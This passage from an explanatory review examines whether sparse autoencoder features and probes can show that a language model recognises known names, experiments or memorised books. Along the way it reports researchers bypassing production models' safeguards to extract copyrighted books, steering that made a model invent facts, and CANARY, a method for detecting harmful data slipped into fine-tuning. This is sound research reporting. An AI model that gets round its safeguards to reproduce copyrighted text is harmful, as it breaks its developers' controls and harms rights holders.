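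*Qwen-Scope* describes a common alternative, which is to compare a feature's average activity in the two groups. This can rank features very differently from the separation score. For example, one feature might have a value of 50 on 2 of 100 known prompts, and another a value of 1 on 90 of them, with both at zero on all other prompts. The first has a slightly larger average difference (1 against 0.9), but the second has a much higher separation score (0.9 against 0.02). The separation score seems better for testing whether the model knows the typical prompt.

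A high score could still come from a feature that only recognises, say, famous basketball players. Ferrando and colleagues therefore computed the score separately for each kind of name and ranked features by their lowest score. This is the max-min rule, because it picks the feature with the maximum of these minimums. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Feature | Players | Films | Songs | Cities | Average | Lowest |
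| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Feature A has the better average, but the rule picks feature B, which works for every kind of name.

They also excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of tokens from a large collection of ordinary text. Without this filter, the search could pick a feature for something much more common than well-known names.

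The rule produced one known-entity feature and one unknown-entity feature for each model. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". These pairs look so similar that the features can't simply be responding to names that sound like a player or a film.

### Newer songs and predictable words

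As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues collected 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. If the features track knowledge, the known-entity feature should mostly be silent on these titles and the unknown-entity feature should mostly be active:

| Model | Known-entity feature active | Unknown-entity feature active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
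| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The features show the expected pattern in all three models, but neither reliably classifies a single title. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature missed nearly half of the new songs. In Gemma 2 9B, the known-entity feature was active on more than a fifth of them. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may appear in the training data because a new song can share its title with an old one, so some of these errors may come from wrong labels.

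The features might also track only how predictable the words are. "Men" is easy to predict after "12 Angry", while the words of an unfamiliar title are harder to predict. If that were all the features tracked, the SAE would add little to the perplexity check that Barrie and Törnberg proposed. Ferrando and colleagues compared the features' activity with the probability the model had given each token in a large body of text, and found correlations of at most 0.067.

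This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a feature that is almost always silent can't correlate strongly with much. The known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on 0.6% of tokens. Treat it as simply on or off, and suppose that the token probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.35. Even if tokens with the feature on were more predictable by 0.3 on average, which is a large difference, the correlation would be

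0.3 × √(0.006 × 0.994) / 0.35 ≈ 0.07

about the same as the correlation they found. A more convincing check would compare known and unknown names whose words are equally predictable.

### Steering the model with the features

To test whether these features affect the model's behavior, Ferrando and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2, which sometimes declines to answer because it lacks the information. They steered the model with one feature at a time on 100 questions about unknown names, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

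When steered with the unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost every time. When steered with the known-entity feature, it declined slightly less often than it did without steering. In one example, the unsteered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, but made up an answer when steered with the known-entity feature. Steering with ten random features at the same layers and strengths served as a control, because a strong enough push in any direction might disrupt the model and change its answers.

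The push was also strong, at about twice the length of the activation, and its effect depended on the exact strength. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin, although its other answers had shown that it didn't know him. At strengths of 200 to 400, the steered model declined to answer. At 500 it began to describe him as a soccer player, and at 1,200 its answer started with a fragment of nonsense.

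For this reason, removing the unknown-entity direction was probably a more telling experiment than adding it. They changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along this direction, and the model declined to answer far less often. This suggests that the model normally uses the direction when it declines, whereas the steering result alone shows only that adding a large amount of it has an effect.

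Steering with the unknown-entity feature also made later layers attend less to the name, and steering with the known-entity feature made them attend more. This fits the idea that the features help control whether the model looks up facts. The results were less consistent in other models. In Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, although the second-best feature did so in nine. In Llama 3.1 8B, the known-entity feature did not reduce how often the model declined to answer.

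Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering shifted the answer only a little. The internal features therefore separated known from unknown names better than the model's own answers did, which is desirable in a test of simulations.

### Predicting wrong answers

A model may recognise a name but still get a particular fact wrong. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ran a second search, for features that activate differently on questions the model answers correctly and questions it gets wrong. They left out questions it declined to answer. This time they read the activations at the tokens between the question and the answer, hypothesising that these tokens gather information about the whole question.

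Because the difference might be one of degree, they replaced the separation score with a t-statistic:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a feature's average activity, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of prompts. The subscript 1 refers to correct answers and 2 to wrong ones. The t-statistic is far from zero if the two averages differ by much more than we would expect from random variation.

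The best feature in Gemma 2B IT, an older and smaller chat model, had an AUROC of 73.2. This means that, given a random wrong answer and a random correct one, the feature is more active before the wrong answer about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a threshold tuned on the validation set, its F1 score was 72 out of 100. F1 combines the share of wrong answers that the feature flags with the share of flagged answers that are wrong. The feature would still misjudge many individual answers.

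In ordinary text, the same feature was active on sentences about things nobody has disclosed, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. A simulation prompt could therefore trigger it just by describing missing information, such as an auction where the bidders don't know each other's valuations, even if the model knows the literature on auctions well.

### The known-entity circuit and later replications

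Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's closed models, has a related circuit, which *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* summarises as known-entity features that suppress a default refusal. Features for "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. The model apologised when asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. For Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "basketball". When researchers at Anthropic activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

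The circuit can also misfire. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The known-entity features were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognised his name but had not learned which papers were his. Similarly, a model might recognise a bargaining experiment but get its findings wrong.

*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* looks for the same mechanism in a smaller model, using transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that reconstruct what an MLP computes. Without steering, the model gave "basketball" a 3.4% probability of following "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". Adding the 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Batkin raised the probability to 12.5% at twice their strength, but lowered it to 1.6% at five times their strength. This is weak evidence about recognition,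 because some of the features probably represent basketball itself.

A second experiment in the same post ablated 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the unknown names. This lowered the model's prediction by 1.8%, while ablating random sets of 535 features lowered it by 7.0% on average. The post concludes that the shared features are not specific to recognition. But the drop per feature was about 0.017% for the shared features and 0.013% for the random ones, so the comparison gives little reason to think that the shared features matter less or more than others.

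Evidence from newer models comes mostly from linear probes. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve chat models, including ones from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, on 1,440 Polish entities and a set of invented ones. Probes separated real from invented entities in every family. In two families adapted to Polish, probe scores also rose with an entity's popularity on Wikipedia, with average rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11, so the probes detected that an entity was real but hardly distinguished obscure entities from famous ones.

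Brzezinka also steered Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction. Steering one way raised the model's refusal rate on questions about well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and steering the other way lowered its refusal rate on unknown entities from 73% to zero. These results closely resemble what Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2, two generations earlier. They are good evidence that chat models still represent familiarity, although they don't show that an SAE would isolate it as a single feature.

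*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) finds, first in a Polish model and then in two versions of Gemma 4, that a model's familiarity with an entity does not always match the reliability of its facts about that entity. In the paper's attention measurements, the familiarity signal was spread over many partly overlapping components, another reason not to expect one feature to capture the whole signal.

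### From names to scenarios

Ferrando and colleagues point out that their method works for any feature with two classes, so in principle a researcher could replace the known names with established experiments and the unknown names with newly invented experiments. The separation score would work the same way, but the prompts are harder to prepare and the result is harder to interpret.

A name has a last token, but a scenario doesn't have one place where the model must have recognised it. The rules of an ultimatum game might take five sentences, and the important one, that both players get nothing if the responder refuses, could come anywhere among them. It is tempting to count a feature as active if it is active on any token of the prompt. But suppose a feature is active on a random 0.5% of tokens. In a 300-token prompt, the probability that it is active at least once is

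1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

so it would appear to recognise most prompts, whatever they were about. The feature could still score close to zero if both groups of prompts had the same length, but longer descriptions of known games would give it an undeserved advantage.

The other simple choice is to read only the last token, as *Qwen-Scope* does to compare sets of test questions. In a chat prompt, this is usually the same formatting marker, so any difference in its activation must come from the earlier text. But the model may already be preparing its answer there, so the activation could represent "reply with a number" more than "this is an ultimatum game". *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) proposes SAEs that work on chunks of text instead of single tokens, which would suit scenarios better in principle, but the public SAEs for large models read one token at a time. With these SAEs, a researcher can compare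 a few token positions on the training prompts, choose one, and use it for the test prompts.

Labels are also less certain for experiments than for films, where it is easy to check whether the model knows who the director was. For an experiment, a researcher could describe the rules without naming the game and ask what participants usually did, in a separate conversation so that the question doesn't affect the simulation. But, as with the naming game, a model can often work out a plausible answer from the rules even if it doesn't know the experiment.

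*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) counts the name of a person or project as recognised only if the model gives a specific fact it could not have guessed. This stricter rule would help here. For the ultimatum game, "people reject unfair offers" would fail, while details of a particular study, such as its location and unusual results, would pass. When the researchers repeated the test on 240 names in Chinese, no group's recognition rate changed by more than 0.04. An earlier version had given higher scores to answers that covered more points, and Chinese-named groups seemed to do better in Chinese only because the answers were longer.

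For the unknown group, *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses invented names such as "Jaime Vasquez", so it doesn't need to quiz the model. An invented game is less certain to be unfamiliar to the model than an invented name. If the game has a proposer, a responder and a sum of money, the model may recognise it as a kind of ultimatum game. If it has none of the usual elements, it will differ from the known games in much more than familiarity.

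There are also far fewer well-known experiments than well-known films, so the scores are less precise. With 200 prompts in each group, the score of 0.73 from the earlier example has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.07. With 20, the same rates give about ±0.21. Rewording each game ten times doesn't solve this, because the ten versions aren't independent examples. All versions of a game also need to be on the same side of the split between training and test prompts. Otherwise, a feature that only detects the ultimatum game could do well on the test prompts and be mistaken for a general recognition feature.

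The search might still find a feature that is active on established experiments of every kind, from bargaining games to studies of conformity. The max-min rule favours such a feature, but the feature would not show which experiment the model had recognised. The feature that Ferrando and colleagues found for known names is similarly general. It would be active in a simulation prompt that mentioned San Francisco or LeBron James, even if the game itself was new.

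To find out which literature the model has connected with a prompt, a researcher also needs narrower features, which take different contrasts to find. Comparing ultimatum games with dictator games, in which the second player can't refuse, would help separate features for the ultimatum game from features for sharing money in general. Disguised versions, such as the story of the two sisters and their inheritance, would show whether a feature still responds without the usual vocabulary. A feature that passed both tests would be a much better sign that the model had recognised this particular game than a general feature for familiar material, even one with a higher separation score.

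## Testing for memorised text, books and training documents

It is easier to verify that a model has memorised a text than that it has recognised a scenario. If a model reproduces a long passage of a book word for word, it must have stored the passage in some form, and anyone with a copy of the book can confirm the match. A feature that responds to a disguised ultimatum game is good evidence that the model recognised the game, but no outside record can confirm it.

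### Extracting books from a model

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that was part of the training data for the Llama and Pythia models. The researchers took 100 tokens of a book at a time, gave the model the first 50, and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the other 50:

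p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given all the tokens before it. The product of 50 of these is normally tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce the passage only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token, or a perplexity of about 1.15.

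They then moved ten characters forward and repeated the test, all the way through the book. The share of the book covered by passages above a given probability varied enormously:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, p ≥ 1% | Same book, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

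All three models had both books in their training data, so failure to extract a text is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on it. The amount extracted also depends on how much of the text the prompt supplies. 50-token prompts extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, while 800-token prompts extracted nearly 80%.

A successful extraction is much more informative, as two control experiments confirm. Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, reproduced almost nothing from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The exceptions were widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The researchers also tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. In one of these, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage came close to the threshold apart from copyright notices and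 popular quotes.

Llama 3.1 70B could regenerate *Harry Potter* from only the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D" and the chapter headings, continuing from its own output. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

Commercial chat models can reproduce books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more, counting only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed the models' safeguards. GPT-4.1 still refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% is a poor measure of what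 it has memorised. *Harry Potter* was also unusual, since most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

Extraction could label passages for a search like the one Ferrando and colleagues ran on names. Because a model often memorises only parts of a book, a researcher could compare the features active on passages it can reproduce with those active on passages it can't. The author and style would be the same in both groups, though the reproduced passages might be more famous. The models with public SAEs also aren't ideal for this. Llama 3.1 8B, which Llama Scope covers, memorised far less of the Coates book than the 70B version did.

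### Why a single document is hard to detect

Most training documents are quoted online far less often than *Harry Potter*. A paper on bargaining, for example, may have appeared in the training data only once or twice, so membership inference has to rely on weaker signs than recitation. The simplest is the *loss*, the logarithm of perplexity, which should be slightly lower on a text the model has trained on. Other versions measure the loss on only the least predictable tokens, or compare the loss on the text with the loss on slightly altered copies.

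*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reviews how well these methods work. Duan and colleagues tested them on Pythia models, using the training and test portions of the Pile, the text collection those models were trained on. The methods did barely better than chance. Duan and colleagues attributed this to the models having seen most texts only about once, and to many texts in the test portion closely resembling texts in the training portion. For example, if 39 of 40 copies of a news agency's report are in the training data, the remaining copy counts as a non-member even though the model has effectively seen it.

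A small calculation shows how weak the signal can be. Suppose that one pass over a text lowers its loss by 0.02, while losses vary between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5. A random training text would then have a lower loss than a random other text only about 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But if we compare the average loss of 10,000 training texts with that of 10,000 others, the standard error of the difference is

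0.5 × √(2/10,000) ≈ 0.007

and a gap of 0.02 is nearly three times as large. This is the idea behind *dataset inference*, in which Maini and colleagues combine weak signs over a whole collection instead of judging each text.

This works only if the two groups are very similar, because a difference in style could also easily shift the average loss by 0.02. Many published tests don't meet this condition. For example, the WikiMIA benchmark uses Wikipedia articles about events before a model's training cutoff as members and articles about later events as non-members. Das and colleagues showed that a classifier could tell the two groups apart well without using the language model, because the articles differ in topic and style.

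Reading activations does not avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect membership and reported an AUROC of 69.8 on WikiMIA, against 65.5 for the best competing method. They also tested it on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on certain test questions, where the included and excluded questions came from the same source. The probe's AUROC there was 54.0 for questions included once and 51.9 for questions included twice, where chance is 50. A probe that detected memorisation should have scored higher on the questions included twice.

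### Evidence in the reconstruction error

Membership is easier to detect after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of documents, often with several passes over each one. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned Pythia, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters. Verbatim memorisation rose sharply within the first few passes.

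*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, listed for ICML 2026, tests whether an SAE preserves the evidence that a document was part of the fine-tuning data. The researchers split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, then trained a membership detector on each part. In controlled experiments with Pythia models, the detector trained on the reconstruction performed worse than one with access to the full activations, while the detector trained on the error recovered much of the loss. The error carried more evidence of membership than the reconstruction in all ten model-SAE pairs, which covered six model architecture families.

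Adding a third entry to the two-entry activation from the first section shows how this could happen. Suppose a fine-tuning document gives (2.0, 1.0, 0.1) and a similar document from outside the fine-tuning data gives (2.0, 1.0, −0.1). If neither of the SAE's two features has any length in the third direction, the SAE rebuilds both activations as (1.8, 0.8, 0). A detector that uses only the features can't tell the documents apart, but one that uses the errors can, because they are (0.2, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2, −0.1). Ignoring the third entry adds only 0.01 to the SAE's squared error, about 0.2% of the activation's squared length, so training puts little pressure on the SAE to use a feature for it.

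The researchers checked whether the pattern could be explained by differences between members and non-members in length, vocabulary or overall activation size, or by chance, which they tested by shuffling the membership labels. None of these explained it. Another possible explanation is that the SAEs were made for the original models. If so, we would expect some of the evidence to end up in the reconstruction error, because the dictionary was made before the models were fine-tuned.

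The study's abstract ranks the two detectors but gives no scores, so the gap could be large or small. Even so, the ranking suggests that someone searching an SAE's features for traces of a particular paper could miss them. It would be sensible to save the reconstruction error and train a detector on it too. But the error has no labelled features, so that detector can suggest that a document was in the training data but can't show what the model learned from it.

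These results concern documents the model saw in fine-tuning. They don't show that scenario recognition, which may draw on thousands of texts, is also found mainly in the reconstruction error.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If a model is available from both before and after fine-tuning, a researcher can run the same prompts through each version and see which features have changed. *CANARY* (Parekh, preprint, June 2026) uses this comparison to check whether someone has secretly added harmful examples to a model's fine-tuning data.

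The method subtracts the original model's activation at the last token of a prompt from the fine-tuned model's, and encodes the difference with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. It sets the features that mostly reflect writing style and formatting to zero, then decodes the rest. The prompt's score is the squared length of the decoder's output, and the model's score is the average over 10 to 30 prompts.

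Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on medical advice, 1% to 20% of which was harmful. The scores separated contaminated from clean models almost perfectly at every level, with an AUROC of 1.000 even at 1%. A method based on the model's output detected no contamination until the harmful share reached 7.5%. Fine-tuning on harmless text in a legal persona, or on random tokens, gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so the scores weren't responding to just any change to the model. At 5% contamination, the AUROC was at least 0.95 for three of the four model families tested.

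The gap between clean and contaminated models was 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination and 3.67 at 20%. Twenty times as much harmful advice hardly changed the gap, although the preprint's formula for the detection limit assumes that the shift grows in proportion to the contamination. This casts some doubt on what the score measures. The effect may saturate almost immediately, or something other than the harmful advice may distinguish the contaminated models.

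In a separate task, comparing the two models' output probabilities without an SAE identified harmful prompts as well as the SAE score did. Both methods had an AUROC of 0.96, while the unfiltered difference in activations had 0.88. Unlike the output comparison, the SAE also provides a list of the features that changed.

The same design could test how training on the research literature changes a model used in a simulation. A researcher could fine-tune one copy on papers about bargaining and another on equally long papers about an unrelated subject, such as soil chemistry, then compare their features on an ultimatum game. Parekh's score in its current form would probably miss the change, since training on harmless data did not affect it. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas do something closer to this in *MoRFI*. They fine-tune models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on new facts and look for SAE directions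 that contribute to the false answers such training can cause.

Such a comparison could show that the bargaining papers changed the model, but not that any particular paper was in the training data. Suppose that fine-tuning on 1,000 papers raises the average activity of a bargaining feature from 1.0 to 1.2. If each paper contributes equally, leaving one out would lower the result by 0.0002, which is far too little to notice. Measuring the feature on each paper separately wouldn't help much either, because the feature would also be more active on a new bargaining paper that the model has never seen.

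Fine-tuning also lowers a model's loss on texts similar to the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports this effect in models that fill in masked words. Across six subject areas, fine-tuning lowered the estimated loss by 2.19 to 2.75 on texts in the fine-tuning data and by 1.39 to 2.12 on texts outside it. In every area, the drop on unseen texts was at least half the drop on training texts. A researcher who saw the loss on a text fall by 1.5 might therefore conclude that the model had trained on that text, when it had only trained on similar ones.

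The comparison also needs a useful model from before the training being tested. For fine-tuning, this is the model before it was fine-tuned. Pretraining has no equivalent, because a model starts with random weights and can't yet process language. This limits the method for people who run simulations, since most of the data that worries them was in pretraining.

### Reading a corpus from a model's features

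Researchers can use a model's features to study its training data as a whole, without comparing two versions of the model. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model from scratch on 37 novels (about 7.6 million tokens) by ten women, including Jane Austen, the Brontë sisters and George Eliot. They then trained an SAE on each of the model's eight layers and tested the features on 665 short prompts labelled with 11 concepts such as marriage, wealth, duty and scandal.

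For each concept, they computed every feature's separation score between prompts with and without the concept. They kept the features with positive scores and ranked them by how well their activity sorted prompts with the concept above those without it.

The clearest features were for men. One in layer 6 had an average precision of 0.74 for male prompts (1 would be a perfect ranking), although the averages per layer were only between 0.22 and 0.27. There were more features for women, but they usually also responded to something else, such as family. Gender, family and marriage were linked throughout the model. In the last layer, marriage was also strongly linked to wealth and society but only weakly to love, which Mahran and Simbeck consider a good match for how these novels treat marriage.

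Some of these links may come from the prompts. For example, Mahran and Simbeck labelled "His wife" as male, female and marriage, so a feature that responds to the word "wife" would count towards all three, whatever the novels were like. They acknowledge that the results depend on their choice of concepts and prompts. Running the same prompts through a model trained on, say, detective stories would show which links are specific to the corpus. Without that comparison, the study shows that the features fit a corpus the researchers already knew. Working out an unknown corpus from the features would be harder.

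Even a perfect description of the themes wouldn't show whether *Emma* was one of the 37 novels. Perplexity can also mislead, because it depends partly on a text's style. The study's model had a perplexity of 60.4 on text held back from its own corpus and 72.4 on three novels by other women of the period. It had trained on neither, so the lower perplexity was not a sign of membership.

### Suppressing memorised text

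A more direct way to connect features with memorised text is to change the features and see whether the model can still recite the text. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 9B for the opening lines of 40 famous books while steering it with SAE features. Strong steering in either direction sharply reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the real openings.

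Suri and colleagues picked these features at random, so the result doesn't show that the features held the memory. In each of 100 runs, they drew a layer, one of its 131,072 features and a steering strength, and no feature stood out. When they asked for the opening of *Harry Potter* while boosting a feature for San Francisco, the model described a chilly morning in San Francisco. A feature for cats led it to call "meow" a popular name. The model may still have stored the opening but been unable to produce it under so much interference.

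The steering damaged other abilities as well. In a second task, the model had to paraphrase sentences from the news:

| Layer steered | BERTScore | METEOR | Perplexity relative to no steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 59.4 | 33.6 | 1.0 |
| 31 | 50.3 | 21.9 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 46.0 | 17.6 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 42.2 | 13.9 | 2.2 |

BERTScore and METEOR both measure how close a paraphrase is to reference sentences, so higher is better. The scores here are averages over all steering strengths. METEOR fell by about a third even in the least affected layer, though Suri and colleagues call the degradation minimal. Reasoning scores in that layer stayed near normal. In layer 9, strong steering left the model barely able to follow instructions. They recommend moderate strengths in late layers, but by moderate they mean 50 to 100, the upper half of the range they tried.

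To show that certain features store a memorised text, a researcher would have to select them before the steering test, based on their response to that text. Steering with them should then disrupt the model's recitation of the text more than steering with random features at the same strength, and the model should still be able to recite other books.

Parekh comes closer to this kind of targeting. Suppressing a handful of features specific to the contaminated model reduced its harmful answers from 70% to 10% without increasing perplexity. But perplexity is a narrow measure of a model's abilities, so the suppression may have caused harm that it didn't detect. The model may also retain what it learned, even though it gives fewer harmful answers.

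This matters for *unlearning*, which aims to remove particular content from a trained model. A developer might edit a model until the features active on a deleted document look like those for one it was never trained on. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* warns that methods that work only on the features may leave the evidence in the reconstruction error, where a detector can still find it. A social scientist who ablates an "ultimatum game" feature and reruns the simulation faces the same uncertainty. If the offers don't change, the model may never have used its knowledge of the game, or it may have used a part the feature doesn't cover.

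### Separating memory from surface differences

Braun's study is the most careful attempt so far to test whether a model's activations show that it was trained on a set of test questions. It uses linear probes instead of SAEs, but its controls would apply equally to SAE features.

First, the groups of texts must differ only in whether the model trained on them, so that someone who sees the texts but not the model cannot tell which group a text belongs to. Randomly assigning texts to groups before training guarantees this, but only people who train the model can do it. Another option is to commission a matching set of new questions. GSM1k is one such set, written to match GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, in the number of steps and how many people could solve each problem. Splitting texts into groups by date, as WikiMIA does, fails this condition.

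Braun also reads the activations before the answer appears. A model that has memorised a test's answers will do better on the test, so a probe that reads the answer could detect the better performance instead of memorisation. The equivalent in a simulation is to read the activations before the player makes an offer. Otherwise a feature for "fair split" might look like recognition of the ultimatum game when it only reflects the offer the model has just made.

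Another control compares a probe's accuracy across the model's layers. If the probe can tell the groups apart at the first stage, before the model has processed the text, it must be using the words themselves. If its accuracy is 60% there and 62% in the middle layers, memory could explain at most the extra two points. But surface differences may also become easier to read in later layers, so Braun subtracts a placebo, which is the same layer-by-layer change in accuracy for groups that differ on the surface to a similar degree but not in whether the model trained on them. If the placebo also rises from 60% to 62%, the subtraction leaves no gain to attribute to memory.

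In simulations where no text was memorised but surface differences became easier to read from deeper layers, a version of the method without the placebo wrongly reported contamination 72% of the time. The full method kept false alarms at the intended rate and could usually detect a rise of one or two percentage points.

It then failed on real Pythia models. When the groups came from different dates, the placebo curve alone varied by up to 29.1 points between layers, far larger than an effect of one or two points. Repeating the placebo estimate with different random splits also gave noticeably different corrections. The study's only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for this uncertainty.

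The method found no contamination in any model, including the ones that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, so a negative result from it can't show that a model is uncontaminated. Braun concludes that we still don't know whether models have a direction for familiarity with a text.

Ferrando and colleagues and Brzezinka did find signals of familiarity for names, but this difference may be due to repetition. Michael Jordan appears in a vast number of documents, while the contaminated models had seen each test question only once or a few times, so a model could plausibly form a clear signal for the name and not for the question. The ultimatum game probably also appears in many documents, whereas a model has probably seen an individual paper about it only a few times.

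### Paraphrased training data

Training data can contain a finding without containing the text that first reported it. A common way to look for contamination is to search the training data for sequences of words that also appear in the test. Braun cites work by Yang and colleagues in which this search missed paraphrased test questions that still raised models' scores. Suppose a paper reports that "most proposers offered between 40 and 50 percent", and a textbook says that people usually gave away a little less than half. The two sentences share no phrase, but a model could learn the result from either.

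Most of the other tests also miss paraphrases. A model that learned the finding from the textbook can't recite the paper, so extraction fails. Its loss on the paper may be slightly lower, but its loss on any other paper about the same effect would be lower too. A test by Oren and colleagues checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a set of questions in its published order than in a shuffled order. The test gives reliable p-values, but a paraphrase that appeared in the training data without the rest of the set contains no information about the order.

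Language models used in simulations probably learn about experiments mostly from paraphrases. The results of famous experiments appear in lecture notes, newspaper columns and popular books, most of which don't quote the original paper. A feature that represents the game itself could respond whichever of these sources the model learned from, so it is a better candidate for detecting this knowledge than a test for memorised text.

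Even so, a model may not use what it has memorised. Magar and Schwartz, whose work Braun also describes, found that models can memorise test questions without answering them any better. The benefit of memorisation depended on how the researchers had fine-tuned the model.

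## Why an active feature may not show learned content

Suppose a search finds a feature that is active on nearly all the known games in a contrast set and on few of the invented ones, and the same feature is active while a model plays an ultimatum game in a simulation. The model may have recognised the game, but there are several other possible explanations, and most need their own control.

### Words and phrases

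The feature may respond only to a word such as "proposer" or "responder", which the known games contain and the invented ones don't. Features of this kind are common. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate in *Tokenized SAEs* that 35% to 45% of the features in a public SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens.

They attribute this to the text used to train SAEs, in which some short phrases appear more than a million times as often as others. The activation at a token also depends heavily on that token and the one or two before it. When Dooms and Wilhelm cut GPT-2's input to the last three tokens, the activation usually stayed close to the original. An SAE can therefore remove much of its reconstruction error by assigning features to common phrases. But a minority of the features they tested in layer 8 did not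 respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed to have more interesting meanings.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested newer models, including Gemma 3 with SAEs from Gemma Scope 2. They searched for reasoning features in much the same way as one would search for recognition features. In each of 22 configurations, they compared worked solutions with ordinary web text and kept the 100 features that differed most. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into the ordinary text. This made between 45% and 90% of the features more active, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the main experiments, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

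For the features that didn't respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write counterexamples, which were either texts without reasoning that activated the feature or paraphrases of reasoning that barely activated it. All 248 features they tested this way failed. The test is strict, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a few exceptions, and a feature that failed might still distinguish reasoning from other text in most cases. A type of game may also be easier to represent with one feature than reasoning is.

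Ma and colleagues also use a simplified model to show why an SAE might keep a word and lose the meaning that goes with it. Suppose a telltale word adds 1 to the activation along one direction, and the meaning of the game adds an equally strong component spread over 100 other directions, at 0.1 each. Suppose also that all these directions are at right angles and each has its own feature. An L1 penalty with weight λ then lowers each feature's activity by λ/2, or sets it to zero if it would become negative. With λ = 0.3, the word's feature has an activity of 0.85 and the other 100 features are at zero.

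In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such shortcuts by randomly replacing 30% of the tokens with "..." while training the SAE. Classifiers that used the resulting features improved on unfamiliar data by only about 1.5 points in one model and 2.4 in another.

The control for a word feature is a pair of rewritten prompts. One describes the game without the telltale words, as in the story of the two sisters and their inheritance. The other uses those words in a different context, such as a news item about first responders and the proposer of a motion in parliament. A feature that is inactive on the first prompt and active on the second is probably tracking the words.

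If the feature is inactive only on the paraphrase, the result is harder to interpret, because the model itself may recognise the game by its vocabulary and miss the disguised version. Asking the model in a separate conversation which game the paraphrase describes would help show whether it recognises the game without the usual vocabulary.

### Features in untrained models

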